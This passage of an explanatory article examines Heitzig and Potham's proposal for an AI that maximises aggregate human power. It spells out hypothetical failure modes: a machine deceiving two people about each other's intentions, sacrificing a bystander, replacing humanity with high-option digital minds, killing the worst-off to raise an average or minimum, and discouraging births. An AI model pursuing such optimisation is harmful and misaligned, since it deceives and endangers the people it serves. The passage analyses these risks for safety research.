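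A machine that counts everyone might also deceive them. In another of the paper's examples, two people can each hold firm or give way, and each does best by doing the opposite of the other. If only one gives way, that person reaches their goal a third of the time and the other always does. If both give way, each succeeds three-quarters of the time, and the rule prefers this outcome. The machine can bring it about by making each believe that the other will hold firm.

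Heitzig and Potham tested an early version of their measure, but only with one person. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way. How it would treat a second person remains untested.

In their later paper, Heitzig and Potham mention using the score as a limit. The AI would help its current user with whatever the user wants, provided that total human power doesn't fall in the long run. The user would keep more of the benefit than under a joint objective, and the AI couldn't follow plans that leave people as a whole with less power. But a limit on the total still lets the AI ruin one bystander if others gain enough. A separate limit for each person would prevent this, but it would also forbid nearly everything, because even an ordinary act like parking a car gets in someone's way.

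### New minds and existing people

If a superintelligence can create minds, a plain sum does very little to protect existing people. A person with 20 bits counts for less than 21 minds with one bit each. If control over computer memory also counts, a single digital mind with a one-terabyte drive outweighs all 8 billion people unless they average 1,000 bits each. The machine could then increase its score by replacing humanity with minds that it would regard as having more options.

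Averaging removes the advantage of numbers, but it rewards the machine for creating a few very powerful minds and for getting rid of people who bring the average down. Once the villager in the example has lost everything, the villager's death would raise the average from 6 bits to 8. Protecting the worst-off has the same flaw if the dead drop out of the count, because killing whoever has the least raises the minimum.

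Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, every mind adds at least slightly to a total that the machine tries to keep low. A very powerful mind can't outweigh everyone else, because the most it can do is bring its own addition close to zero. But each additional mind still makes the total worse. A newborn with one attainable goal would raise the four villagers' total from 0.25 to 1.25. If the machine counted children as they were born, it would have a reason to discourage people from having any.

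Their models avoid both problems by using a fixed list of people. Nobody new joins the list, and someone who dies presumably stays on it with a very low score, as a person in a permanent coma does in one of their examples. Killing people therefore never improves the result, and new minds can't outweigh anyone. But a machine whose list included only people living today would have no reason of its own to protect their great-grandchildren, and after about a century nobody on the list would be left for it to serve.

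Updating the list brings the danger back, even if the machine itself never creates a mind. A company could switch on a billion digital minds and have them added. Under a plain sum, the machine would shift resources from people to these minds because there are so many of them. Under a rule that protects the worst-off, the company would do better to give the minds almost no options, because the machine would then help them first and could take from people until everyone's options were equal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, are likely to arise when an AI operates on a very large scale. Their formula can't resolve these questions, because somebody has to draw up the list before the machine can calculate anything.
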